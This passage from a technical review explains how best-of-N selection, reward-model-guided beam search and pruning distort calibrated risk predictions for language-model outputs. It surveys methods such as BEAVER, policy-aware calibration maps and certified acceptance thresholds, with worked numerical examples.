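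In the experiments, which set a limit of 64 attempts per problem, such errors meant that the system made only about one attempt on average with the original reward model, so it performed no better than a single attempt. After correction, it used 23% to 64% of the allowed attempts on MATH500, and its error rates were 0.7 to 2.2 points higher than with all 64. On AIME it used at least 91% of the allowed attempts for every model, so it saved few attempts on the hard problems.

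The formula guarantees only that the attempts will include a correct solution. The reward model must still select that solution, and it sometimes selects a wrong one.

The same idea works inside a beam search, which normally keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, extends each by several possible next steps, and keeps the best results for the next round. Suppose the search tries eight extensions per partial solution. If the best partial solution has a cautious risk of 60%, the formula gives 10 as the number of attempts needed, so keeping only that one, with its eight attempts, is not enough. If the second-best has a cautious risk of 65%, the formula gives 11, and keeping both provides 16 attempts, which is enough. The search then keeps these two and drops the rest. How much it prunes now depends on the predictions, so replacing or recalibrating the predictor also changes the search setting.

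A narrower search can give better results. With one DeepSeek model on MATH500, a beam search of fixed size got 30% of the answers wrong, while a version that adjusted the number of partial solutions got 17% wrong using about a third as many generations.

### Failure to find a good branch and failure to keep it

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses how a search guided by a process reward model can fail. It calls a partial solution viable if some continuation of it reaches the correct answer. In the simplest case, the search keeps one partial solution at a time. At each step, it can fail because the language model writes no viable continuation, or because it writes one and the search discards it.

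If each continuation independently has a 30% chance of being viable, the chance that none is viable is 5.8% with eight continuations and 0.3% with 16, so a wider search quickly makes this failure less likely.

The search discards a viable continuation when a non-viable one gets a higher score. Joo and Klabjan model each score as the true value plus a bounded bias and normally distributed noise. If there is no bias and the viable continuation's true value is higher by two standard deviations of the noise, a single non-viable continuation still scores higher 8% of the time. With seven such non-viable continuations, at least one scores higher 29% of the time, because one large error in favour of any of them is enough.

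Joo and Klabjan conclude that a wider search may not solve the problem, since it adds non-viable continuations as well as viable ones. But their theorem gives a lower bound on the failure rate, and a rising lower bound would not prove that the rate rises. In the simplest version of their model, widening always helps. That version assumes that there is no bias, that all viable continuations share one true value, and that all non-viable ones share another. A higher score is then always stronger evidence of viability, and a wider search finds a higher top score. Widening can do harm if the highest scores are weaker evidence of viability than slightly lower ones, perhaps because the reward model greatly overrates one kind of mistake.

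Errors accumulate over depth because the search cannot recover a branch that it has dropped. If it keeps a viable branch with probability 1 − δ_t at step t, given that it still had one, the probability that it has one at the end is the product of these terms. With a 98% chance at every step, it is

0.98²⁰ = 67%

after 20 steps and 36% after 50. For a 95% chance of keeping a viable branch through 20 steps, the failure rate per step would have to be below 0.26%.

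This calculation applies to a single problem, and an average over problems can mislead, as it did in the uneven medicines service. If the 2% average loss at the first step comes entirely from a tenth of the problems, about 90% of problems still have a viable branch after 20 steps. A tester therefore has to follow whole searches instead of multiplying the average rate from one step across all the steps.

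Keeping several partial solutions makes the search more tolerant of errors, because a beam that holds w of them fails only if at least w non-viable ones outrank every viable one. But pruning at each step can do worse than waiting until the outputs are complete. In Joo and Klabjan's test with a small Qwen model on MATH-500 and a budget of 16, a beam search guided by the reward model got 27.6% of the problems wrong, compared with 24.8% for best-of-N. With a budget of 64, the two were almost equal. Their own method, which penalises keeping similar partial solutions, got 23.2% wrong at the smaller budget. The reasoning is that similar partial solutions tend to share the same scoring error, so a varied set is less likely to fail all at once.

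Repeated pruning should also affect the predicted risks, because each round favours partial solutions whose risk the reward model has underestimated, as in best-of-N. In the next round, the model scores the longer text from scratch, which may or may not correct the underestimate.

### Bounds that remain valid as the search widens

Search can also measure risk instead of choosing an output. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's reply to a given prompt breaks a rule. A program must be able to check the rule at every point in the text, and later text must not be able to undo a violation. For example, the program might flag a reply as soon as it names a dose above the limit.

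BEAVER builds a tree of possible replies and tracks the probability of each branch. Suppose that after the first few model calls, replies with a total probability of 0.7 have ended without breaking the rule, branches with a total of 0.1 have broken it, and branches with a total of 0.2 are unfinished. The risk is then between 0.1, if none of the unfinished branches break the rule, and 0.3, if they all do. BEAVER then extends the unfinished branches. If 0.12 of their probability ends safely, 0.03 breaks the rule and 0.05 remains unfinished, the range narrows to between 0.13 and 0.18.

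If the search prunes the remaining 5% of the probability to save memory, the range stays at 13% to 18%. BEAVER still counts the pruned probability as unresolved, so the range is valid whichever branches it drops. However, further search can no longer make the range narrower than 5 percentage points.

Bounds on the risk can stay valid throughout the search without being calibrated predictions. A range of 0 to 100% is always valid but useless. A lower bound of 13% is correct for a prompt whose true risk is 80%, but a service that used it as the predicted risk would expect far too few violations. As the search continues, the bounds move closer together while the true risk stays the same, provided the sampling rule doesn't change. If the service changes the temperature or restricts the next tokens differently, the branch probabilities change and the old range no longer applies.

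Suresh and colleagues tested 12 open models for leaked email addresses, insecure code, stereotypes and toxic text. They called a case risky if the lower bound on its risk was above 10%. They found 2.5 to 3.3 times as many risky cases with BEAVER as with a sampling method given ten times the budget. The sampling method adds up the probabilities of the distinct replies drawn, which is very inefficient for long replies because each has a tiny probability. An ordinary count of violations with a confidence interval would probably be a stronger baseline, though its guarantee would be statistical rather than certain.

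*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) computes only a lower bound on the probability of a violation, which here means a continuation that reproduces a passage from the training data almost word for word. At each step, the search considers the 40 most likely next tokens, rescales their probabilities as the sampler does, and keeps the 20 most probable partial texts. It then adds up the exact probabilities of the near-copies it found. Any near-copies it missed would add to this total, so the true risk is at least as high.

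For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the exact text had a probability of 14.3%, and two near-copies had probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7%, so the risk of generating the passage or a near-copy was at least 35.8%. For another passage, with a risk of about 1%, the search found 89% of the risk estimated from 10,000 samples, using about as much computation as 20 samples. Twenty ordinary samples would have an 82% chance of containing no near-copy.

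The method works because a memorised passage and its near-copies have a high probability, and beam search is designed to find high-probability outputs. Excessive doses, however, could appear in thousands of differently worded replies, each very unlikely. The search would find few of them, so the lower bound could be close to zero even if the total risk were high. A low bound from this method is therefore not evidence of safety.

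### A candidate that pruning loses

A wider beam can find less risk than a narrower one, as the following constructed example is meant to show. A model's first token is A with probability 0.5, B with 0.45 or C with 0.05. After A, the next token is A1 with probability 0.4, or A2 or A3 with 0.3 each. After B, it is B1 or B2 with 0.5 each. Every reply that starts with A and then A1 breaks the rule with its third and final token, and no other reply breaks it. The true risk is therefore 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

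After two tokens, B1 and B2 have a total probability of 0.225 each, A1 has 0.20, and everything else has less.

| Beam width | Kept after one token | Kept after two tokens | Lower bound on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A1 | 20% |
| 2 | A, B | B1, B2 | 0% |
| 3 | A, B, C | B1, B2, A1 | 20% |

The search finds the risky branch with a beam width of one or three, but prunes it with a width of two. A width of one works because the search drops B before B's continuations can compete with A1. All three bounds are valid, since none exceeds 20%. But someone who treated them as predicted risks would see the risk disappear and return as the beam widened, although the model and its sampler had not changed.

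A tester can avoid this by running several widths and keeping the highest bound, which is valid because all the bounds are valid. BEAVER avoids it by continuing the same search, so its bounds never get looser. The precaution works only for measurement, because if a deployed service used the same beam to choose its replies, changing the width could change the reply the user received and therefore the true risk.

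## Restoring calibration for a given search setting

If predicted risks no longer match violation rates after a change to the search, there are two ways to respond. One is to convert the predictor's scores into new probabilities. The other is to look for an acceptance threshold below which the violation rate is very likely to be low enough, without correcting the probabilities themselves. Both need labelled outputs, and both can fail if those outputs came from a different search than the one the service uses.

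### Calibration maps

Three kinds of calibration map are common. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to labelled outputs:

logit(r) = a + b s,

where s is the raw score and r the predicted risk. The constant a raises or lowers all the risks, and b makes them more or less extreme.

For a yes-or-no question, temperature scaling divides the log-odds of a violation by a single constant, T. In one experiment, Zhuang and colleagues fitted a T of 1.60 to a 4-billion-parameter model, which would turn a raw risk of 2% into 8%. Any T above 1 moves every risk towards 50%, so temperature scaling can't correct a predictor that understates risk both below and above 50%.

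Isotonic regression assumes only that the violation rate never falls as the raw score rises. It sorts outputs by score and merges neighbouring groups whose violation rates are in the wrong order. If 8 of 100 outputs violate in one group and 5 of 100 in the group with the next higher scores, both groups get a risk of 6.5%. The resulting map can follow a rising curve of any shape, but it needs more labels than a method that fixes the shape in advance. If the lowest-scoring group has no violations, it gets a risk of exactly zero, although 300 outputs without a violation are compatible with a true rate of almost 1%.

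Fitting any of these maps on individual candidates corrects errors at N = 1, but not the effect of selection. The map preserves the order of the scores, apart from ties, so best-of-N still picks the same candidates. It also gives only one risk for each score, but the correct risk for the low-risk label in the example with easy and hard prompts is 6.5% at N = 1 and 10.7% at N = 8.

The simplest repair is to run the search on labelled prompts and fit the calibration map on the outputs it returns. At N = 8, this map would assign the low-risk label a failure probability of 10.7%. But the same map would overstate the risk at N = 1, so each setting needs its own. Labels also accumulate slowly, because each prompt contributes only one returned output.

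### Adding the other candidates' scores

Zhuang and colleagues propose a policy-aware map, which covers several values of N at once. For best-of-N, it works as follows:

1. Run the search on labelled problems at several values of N and keep the returned answers.
2. Fit a logistic model that predicts whether a returned answer is wrong. Its inputs are the answer's own score, the average score of all the candidates, N and log N.
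3. Apply isotonic regression to the model's predictions.

The average score helps because it reflects the prompt's difficulty. In the easy-and-hard example with eight candidates, one can calculate the risk of a returned low-risk output from the number of candidates with that label:

| Candidates with the low-risk label | Chance that the prompt is hard | Risk of the returned output |
|---|---|---|
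| 8 of 8 | under 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 6 of 8 | 6% | 3.1% |
| 5 of 8 | 59% | 12.5% |
| 4 of 8 | 97% | 19.4% |

A map that ignored the other candidates would assign all these outputs 10.7%. The extra input therefore improves discrimination as well as calibration.

The example also shows a weakness in the logistic model. If five eighths of the candidates have the low-risk label, increasing N from 8 to 32 candidates raises the risk from 12.5% to 16.4%, because the same share in a larger pool is stronger evidence of a hard prompt. If three quarters have the label, the same increase lowers the risk from 3.1% to 2.0%. A model with a separate term for each input can't represent both changes, because its terms for N shift every prediction in the same direction. Zhuang and colleagues list no term that combines N with the average score.

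The approximation was still good on average in their tests. They also adapted the method to systems that route uncertain questions to longer reasoning or to a larger model. For these systems, they grouped the outputs by the score that determines the route and fitted an isotonic map within each group. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, which are positive where the map understates risk.

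| System | Map fitted on individual outputs | Policy-aware map |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, for N from 2 to 32 | +0.8 to +14.6 | −1.2 to +0.3 |
| Uncertain questions sent to longer reasoning | up to +16 | −1.5 to +2.1 |
| Uncertain questions sent to a larger model | +2.3 to +8.4 | −0.6 to +0.5 |
| Selection followed by reasoning | +2.1 to +7.3 at the largest N | −1.4 to +0.7 |

These rows leave out some of the tests. Across all 184 settings, the range shrank from between −11.7 and +20.5 points to between −2.7 and +2.1 points.

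The best-of-N maps used labels only at N = 1, 4 and 16 but gave good results up to N = 32, so the method can interpolate between breadths and extrapolate by one doubling. The maps transferred less well across tasks. When fitted on one distribution of problems and applied to unseen datasets, they still understated risk by up to 6.1 points. Gaps between −7.4 and +4.4 points remained on public records from another developer's system, in which a fast model passes uncertain decisions to a slower one.

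All these figures are averages over the outputs in a setting. A service that accepts outputs at a predicted risk of 1% would need to know the gap in the lowest-risk bins, where underestimating the risk by 2 points would mean three times as many violations as predicted.

### Certified acceptance thresholds

A service that only has to decide which outputs to use without checking them doesn't need accurate probabilities. It can choose a threshold on the raw score and use labels to bound the violation rate among the outputs it accepts. This bound is valid even if the scores are badly calibrated, but the number of outputs the service can accept depends on how well the scores rank them.

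Suppose the target is that at most 5% of accepted outputs are violations. For a given threshold, the tester counts the accepted outputs and the violations among them, then computes the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the violation rate. The threshold passes if this bound is at most 5%, which requires at least 59 accepted outputs with no violations, 93 with one, or 124 with two.

Trying many thresholds on the same labels and keeping the most lenient one that passes would favour thresholds that pass by luck. A Bonferroni correction divides the allowed 5% chance of error among the thresholds. With 20 thresholds, the minimum number of violation-free outputs needed to pass rises from 59 to 117. Zrnic and Fithian use the same principle for their intervals. If the bounds for all the options hold at once, the bound for the chosen option also holds, however it was chosen.

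Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing the 5% among the thresholds. The tester chooses the thresholds and their order in advance, tests each in turn at the full 5%, stops at the first failure, and uses the last threshold that passed. It can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, which has at most a 5% chance.

Zhuang and colleagues set thresholds using fixed-sequence tests with Clopper–Pearson bounds. For best-of-16 and a 5% error target, thresholds set on individual answers let through too many errors in 44 of 67 pairings of generating model and verifier, while thresholds set on the selected answers did so in none.

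Those counts are for whole pairings, and single splits of the data could still miss the target. With best-of-32 on unseen datasets, thresholds set on individual answers gave error rates of 7.6% to 10.1% for the company's three verifiers and missed the target in at least 19 of 20 splits. Thresholds set on selected answers lowered the error rates to between 3.5% and 4.3%, but still missed the target in up to four splits. A 95% guarantee would imply at most about one miss in 20. Four misses are only weak evidence against the method, however, because the splits reuse the same problems and each test half has its own sampling noise.

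An overall certificate can also hide a group of outputs with many violations. If 95% of accepted answers come directly from the model with an error rate of 3%, and the other 5% follow longer reasoning with an error rate of 28%, the overall error rate is still just over 4%. On a set of difficult decisions in Chinese, Zhuang and colleagues found that around 27% to 28% of the accepted answers that followed longer reasoning were wrong under ordinary thresholds. When they certified each route separately, the system accepted no answers from the reasoning route.

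### The number of labels a certificate takes

*Certified by Abstention* tests whether certified thresholds are useful to a team with few labels. Its main experiment uses about 5,300 graded solutions to GSM8K arithmetic problems from seven open models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. The models' error rates ranged from 9% to 67%. Each model had only 167 to 395 problems, about as many as experts could grade by hand, and 67 to 158 of these were used to set the threshold. The scores came from five simple classifiers, including one that used token probabilities and a probe of the model's activations. The experiment repeated the random division of problems 1,000 times for each model and score.

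The main procedure tries up to 20 thresholds with a Bonferroni correction and allows a 10% chance of certifying a bad one. For a target rate α, a total allowance δ and G thresholds, the smallest number of accepted outputs that can pass, with no errors among them, is

m = ln(G/δ) / (−ln(1 − α)), rounded up.

With G = 20 and δ = 10%, this gives 51 outputs for a 10% target, 104 for a 5% target and 528 for a 1% target. Any error among these outputs raises the number needed. If the accepted outputs have an error rate of 5%, certifying a 10% target takes about 195 accepted outputs.

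Most of the calibration sets were therefore too small for strict targets. At a 5% target, coverage was below 0.1% for every score. The paper also set targets at three quarters of each model's error rate. With these targets, the procedure issued a certificate in an average of 10% of the random divisions across 21 combinations of model and score, and mean coverage was 5%.

Testing fewer hypotheses helps. The paper's own procedure fixes the thresholds using training data, skips those that would accept too few outputs to pass, and tests the rest in sequence at the full 10%. At the same targets, it issued certificates in 28% of divisions and raised mean coverage to 16%.

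Better discrimination between correct and incorrect outputs also increases coverage. When the target error rate was the model's own error rate, the probe covered an average of 1.8 times as many outputs as token probabilities did. In simulations with a base error rate of 16% and a target of 12%, a score with an AUROC of 0.76 needed about 500 labelled problems to cover half the outputs, while one with an AUROC of 0.66 covered less than half even with 3,000.

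### Why a rare certificate can be wrong every time

A 90% guarantee means that the procedure ends with a bad threshold for at most 10% of the calibration samples it might receive. Samples that produce no certificate count as successes, since a service that accepts nothing lets through no violations. But the operator relies only on the certificates that the procedure issues. If it issues one with probability F, then

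P(threshold is bad | certificate issued) ≤ δ / F.

With δ = 10%, at most 20% of the certificates are wrong when F is 50%. When F is 10% or less, the limit is 100%, so it gives no protection.

Suppose 8% of the medicines service's replies are violations, its predictor can't rank replies, and the service wants to certify a violation rate of at most 5%. It labels 59 replies and issues a certificate if none is a violation, which has a probability of 0.92^59, or 0.7%. Of 1,000 teams in this position, about seven would get certificates, all of them wrong. The procedure would still meet its 95% guarantee because fewer than 5% of the teams would get a wrong certificate.

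*Certified by Abstention* shows the effect in simulations where the true error rates are known. With an AUROC of 0.82 and a target of 12%, the main procedure issued a certificate for 56% of samples, and only 0.3% of the certificates were wrong. With an AUROC of 0.71 and a target of 8%, it issued one for 0.5% of samples, and 52% of those were wrong. In seven of the eight simulated settings, the median error rate among wrong certificates was only 4% to 12% above the target in relative terms. In the eighth, the procedure issued only two certificates in 20,000 samples, and both had error rates that exceeded the target by more than half.

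### Certificates under best-of-N

For two of its models, the paper then applied thresholds certified on individual answers to best-of-N winners. The target error rates were 16% for Qwen3.5-4B and 10% for Qwen3-4B. The table gives the error rate among accepted winners as a multiple of the target, followed by the coverage of a corrected threshold that was set on best-of-N winners.

| Model and score | Error / target, N = 1 | N = 8 | N = 32 | Corrected coverage, N = 1 | N = 32 |
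|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, token probabilities | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 8.7% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, token probabilities | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.12 | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 0.87 | 1.33 | 1.52 | 2.6% | 0.0% |

In three of the four cases, the error rate rose above the target as N grew. The procedure issued certificates in only 3% to 14% of the random divisions, so these figures are based on few certificates, and the rise is more informative than the exact multiples.

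Setting the threshold on winners restores the guarantee, but at N = 32 it left coverage at 0.5% or less in those three cases. This is probably because winners all have good scores, so the scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones very well. Coverage increased only for the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, where best-of-32 lowered the overall error rate to 12%, already below the 16% target, so the threshold had to reject very little.

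The table of certified thresholds in Zhuang and colleagues' report lists error rates but not coverage, so it is unclear how much their correction for best-of-N reduces coverage. Elsewhere they give some coverage figures for their default system, which doesn't use best-of-N. At a 5% target, that system could accept about half of the decisions from the two larger models, but only 2% from the 4-billion-parameter model.

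### Certifying several settings at once

A team that expects to change N can certify a grid of settings in advance. Learn then Test, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues that *Certified by Abstention* builds on, tests each setting on a preset list and corrects for the number of tests. The team may then use any setting that passes. Three breadths and four thresholds give 12 settings. For a 5% target at 95% confidence, a Bonferroni correction for 12 tests raises the minimum number of accepted outputs from 59 to 107, assuming none has a violation. If the settings only select among finished candidates, one labelled pool can supply the outputs for every setting.

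If changing a setting changes how the system samples, a grid may need a new labelled set for every entry. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, avoid this cost for one kind of search, in which the system samples only from replies whose score passes a threshold. They draw M ordinary replies for each calibration prompt, label them, and calculate what the violation rate would be at any threshold:

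H = (1 − β) × (share that pass and violate) / (β + (1 − β) × (share that pass)).

Here β is a small probability of declining to answer. Declining counts as compliant and ensures that the system always has something to return. If 20 of 32 replies pass, one of those 20 violates, and β is 5%, then H is 4.6%. The method averages H over prompts and picks the most lenient threshold for which the average meets the target, with a margin for sampling error.

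A stricter threshold sometimes makes H worse. In the example, H would rise to 4.8% if the stricter threshold removed one compliant reply. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore replace the curve with a more cautious one that never rises as the threshold tightens. Their guarantee applies to choosing among a batch of M sampled replies, and extends to the model's full distribution of replies only as the number of samples grows.

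Other methods, such as conformal language modelling (Quach and colleagues) and *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang), return a set of answers and guarantee that at least one is acceptable. SAFER first uses labelled questions to find how many candidates it must generate. Suppose that for 15 of 500 questions, none of the first eight candidates is acceptable. The miss rate is 3%, and its 95% upper bound is about 4.6%, so eight candidates are enough to meet a 5% limit. If even the maximum number of candidates can't meet the limit, SAFER reports that the limit is unattainable.

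SAFER then discards the candidates with the most uncertain scores, using a second threshold that controls how often this step loses the acceptable answers. With limits of 5% for generation and 10% for filtering, the guaranteed overall miss rate is

0.05 + 0.10 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 14.5%.

For the medicines service, such a guarantee limits how often every reply in the set states an excessive dose. This would help a pharmacist who picks from the set, but it wouldn't justify returning one reply unchecked, because a set of eight meets the condition even if seven of its replies state an excessive dose.

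### Tests and bounds for individual prompts

All the guarantees so far are averages over prompts. Mohandas instead tests each prompt while the system is running, a method he calls chance-constrained inference. The system samples replies one at a time and an automatic checker labels each of them. After n replies with an observed violation rate v, the true rate lies within

√( ln(2 log₂(2n) / δ) / (2n) )

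of v, with probability at least 1 − δ for all n at once. The system can therefore check after every reply without weakening the guarantee. If the whole range is within the allowed risk, the system returns one further reply. If the whole range is above it, or the sampling budget runs out, the system declines to answer.

In a small experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and an allowed risk of 40%, the system answered all the easy questions, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, many of which asked about things nobody could know. But the reported sample counts don't fit the formula. With δ = 5%, passing takes at least 17 samples even if every reply is compliant, and failing takes at least 7 even if every reply is a violation. The reported averages are 9.3 for easy questions and 6.1 for hard ones, so the experiment is poor evidence for the guarantee as stated.

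The bound also requires a very large number of replies at low risks. Showing that one prompt's risk is at most 2% would take about 7,900 replies without a violation, whereas a single Clopper–Pearson test at a fixed sample size would take 149. The method also assumes independent replies, which rules out beam search, and its guarantee covers a fresh reply, not one chosen by best-of-N selection.

Davidov, Freidkin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict how many replies a model can generate for a prompt before one is unsafe. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, for example, the first 105 are all safe with 90% probability, so the 90% lower bound on the position of the first unsafe reply is 106. This suits best-of-N because if every candidate is safe, any candidate the system returns is safe.

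Labels are hard to collect because most prompts produce no unsafe reply within any practical number of samples. Davidov and colleagues use statistical methods from clinical trials, which have the same problem with patients who are still alive when the study ends. They train a model to predict the bound from the prompt, then use other prompts to adjust the predictions so that they are too high for at most, say, 10% of future prompts. Only prompts with enough sampled replies to test their predicted bound contribute to this adjustment. A prompt that had only a 5% chance of getting enough replies is counted 20 times, and such large weights make the estimate unstable. Their improved version reduces these weights by allocating samples according to each prompt's predicted bound.

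This guarantee has the same weakness as rare certificates. A bound of 1 is always correct, because the first unsafe reply can't come before the first reply. A predictor that gave 90% of prompts a bound of 1 and the rest a bound of one million would satisfy the 90% guarantee even if every bound of one million were wrong. The guarantee would not protect a service that answered only the prompts with high bounds.

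### What may change without new labels

Each method allows different changes to the search before the team has to collect new labels.

| Method | May change | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Map fitted on individual candidates | A cut-off on predicted risk, if every survivor counts | Wrong for selected outputs |
| Policy-aware map | N, near the range used for fitting | No finite-sample guarantee |
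| Threshold certified for one setting | Nothing | Often accepts very little |
| Learn then Test | Any setting on the grid that passed | More labels as the grid grows |
| Threshold on sampled replies (Emmenegger and colleagues) | The target rate, or the scoring model if the team rescores the stored replies | M labels per prompt |
| Guaranteed sets | The two limits, and N up to the maximum sampled | The set may contain violations |
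| Chance-constrained inference | The prompt, model or temperature | Needs an automatic checker and many samples per prompt |
| Bound on the first unsafe reply | N, as long as it stays below the bound, and the rule for choosing among finished replies | Only an average guarantee over prompts |

Certifying a threshold for one setting doesn't certify even a stricter threshold, because the outputs with the lowest scores may violate the constraint more often than those with slightly higher scores. Chance-constrained inference allows the most changes, but only because it collects new verdicts for every prompt.

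A team that keeps a labelled pool of candidates has more freedom than the table shows, because it can replay a new breadth or pruning rule on the pool and refit the map or repeat the certification with the existing labels. But if it keeps trying settings until one passes, it has to correct for every setting it tried.

Stored labels cannot protect against a change of task. *Certified by Abstention* applied thresholds certified on GSM8K to the same models' answers on other benchmarks, in 72 combinations of model, benchmark and score. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 combinations where the new task was harder than the target allowed for, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. The median error rate among accepted answers was 94% of the rate among all answers, so the thresholds barely reduced the error rate on new tasks.
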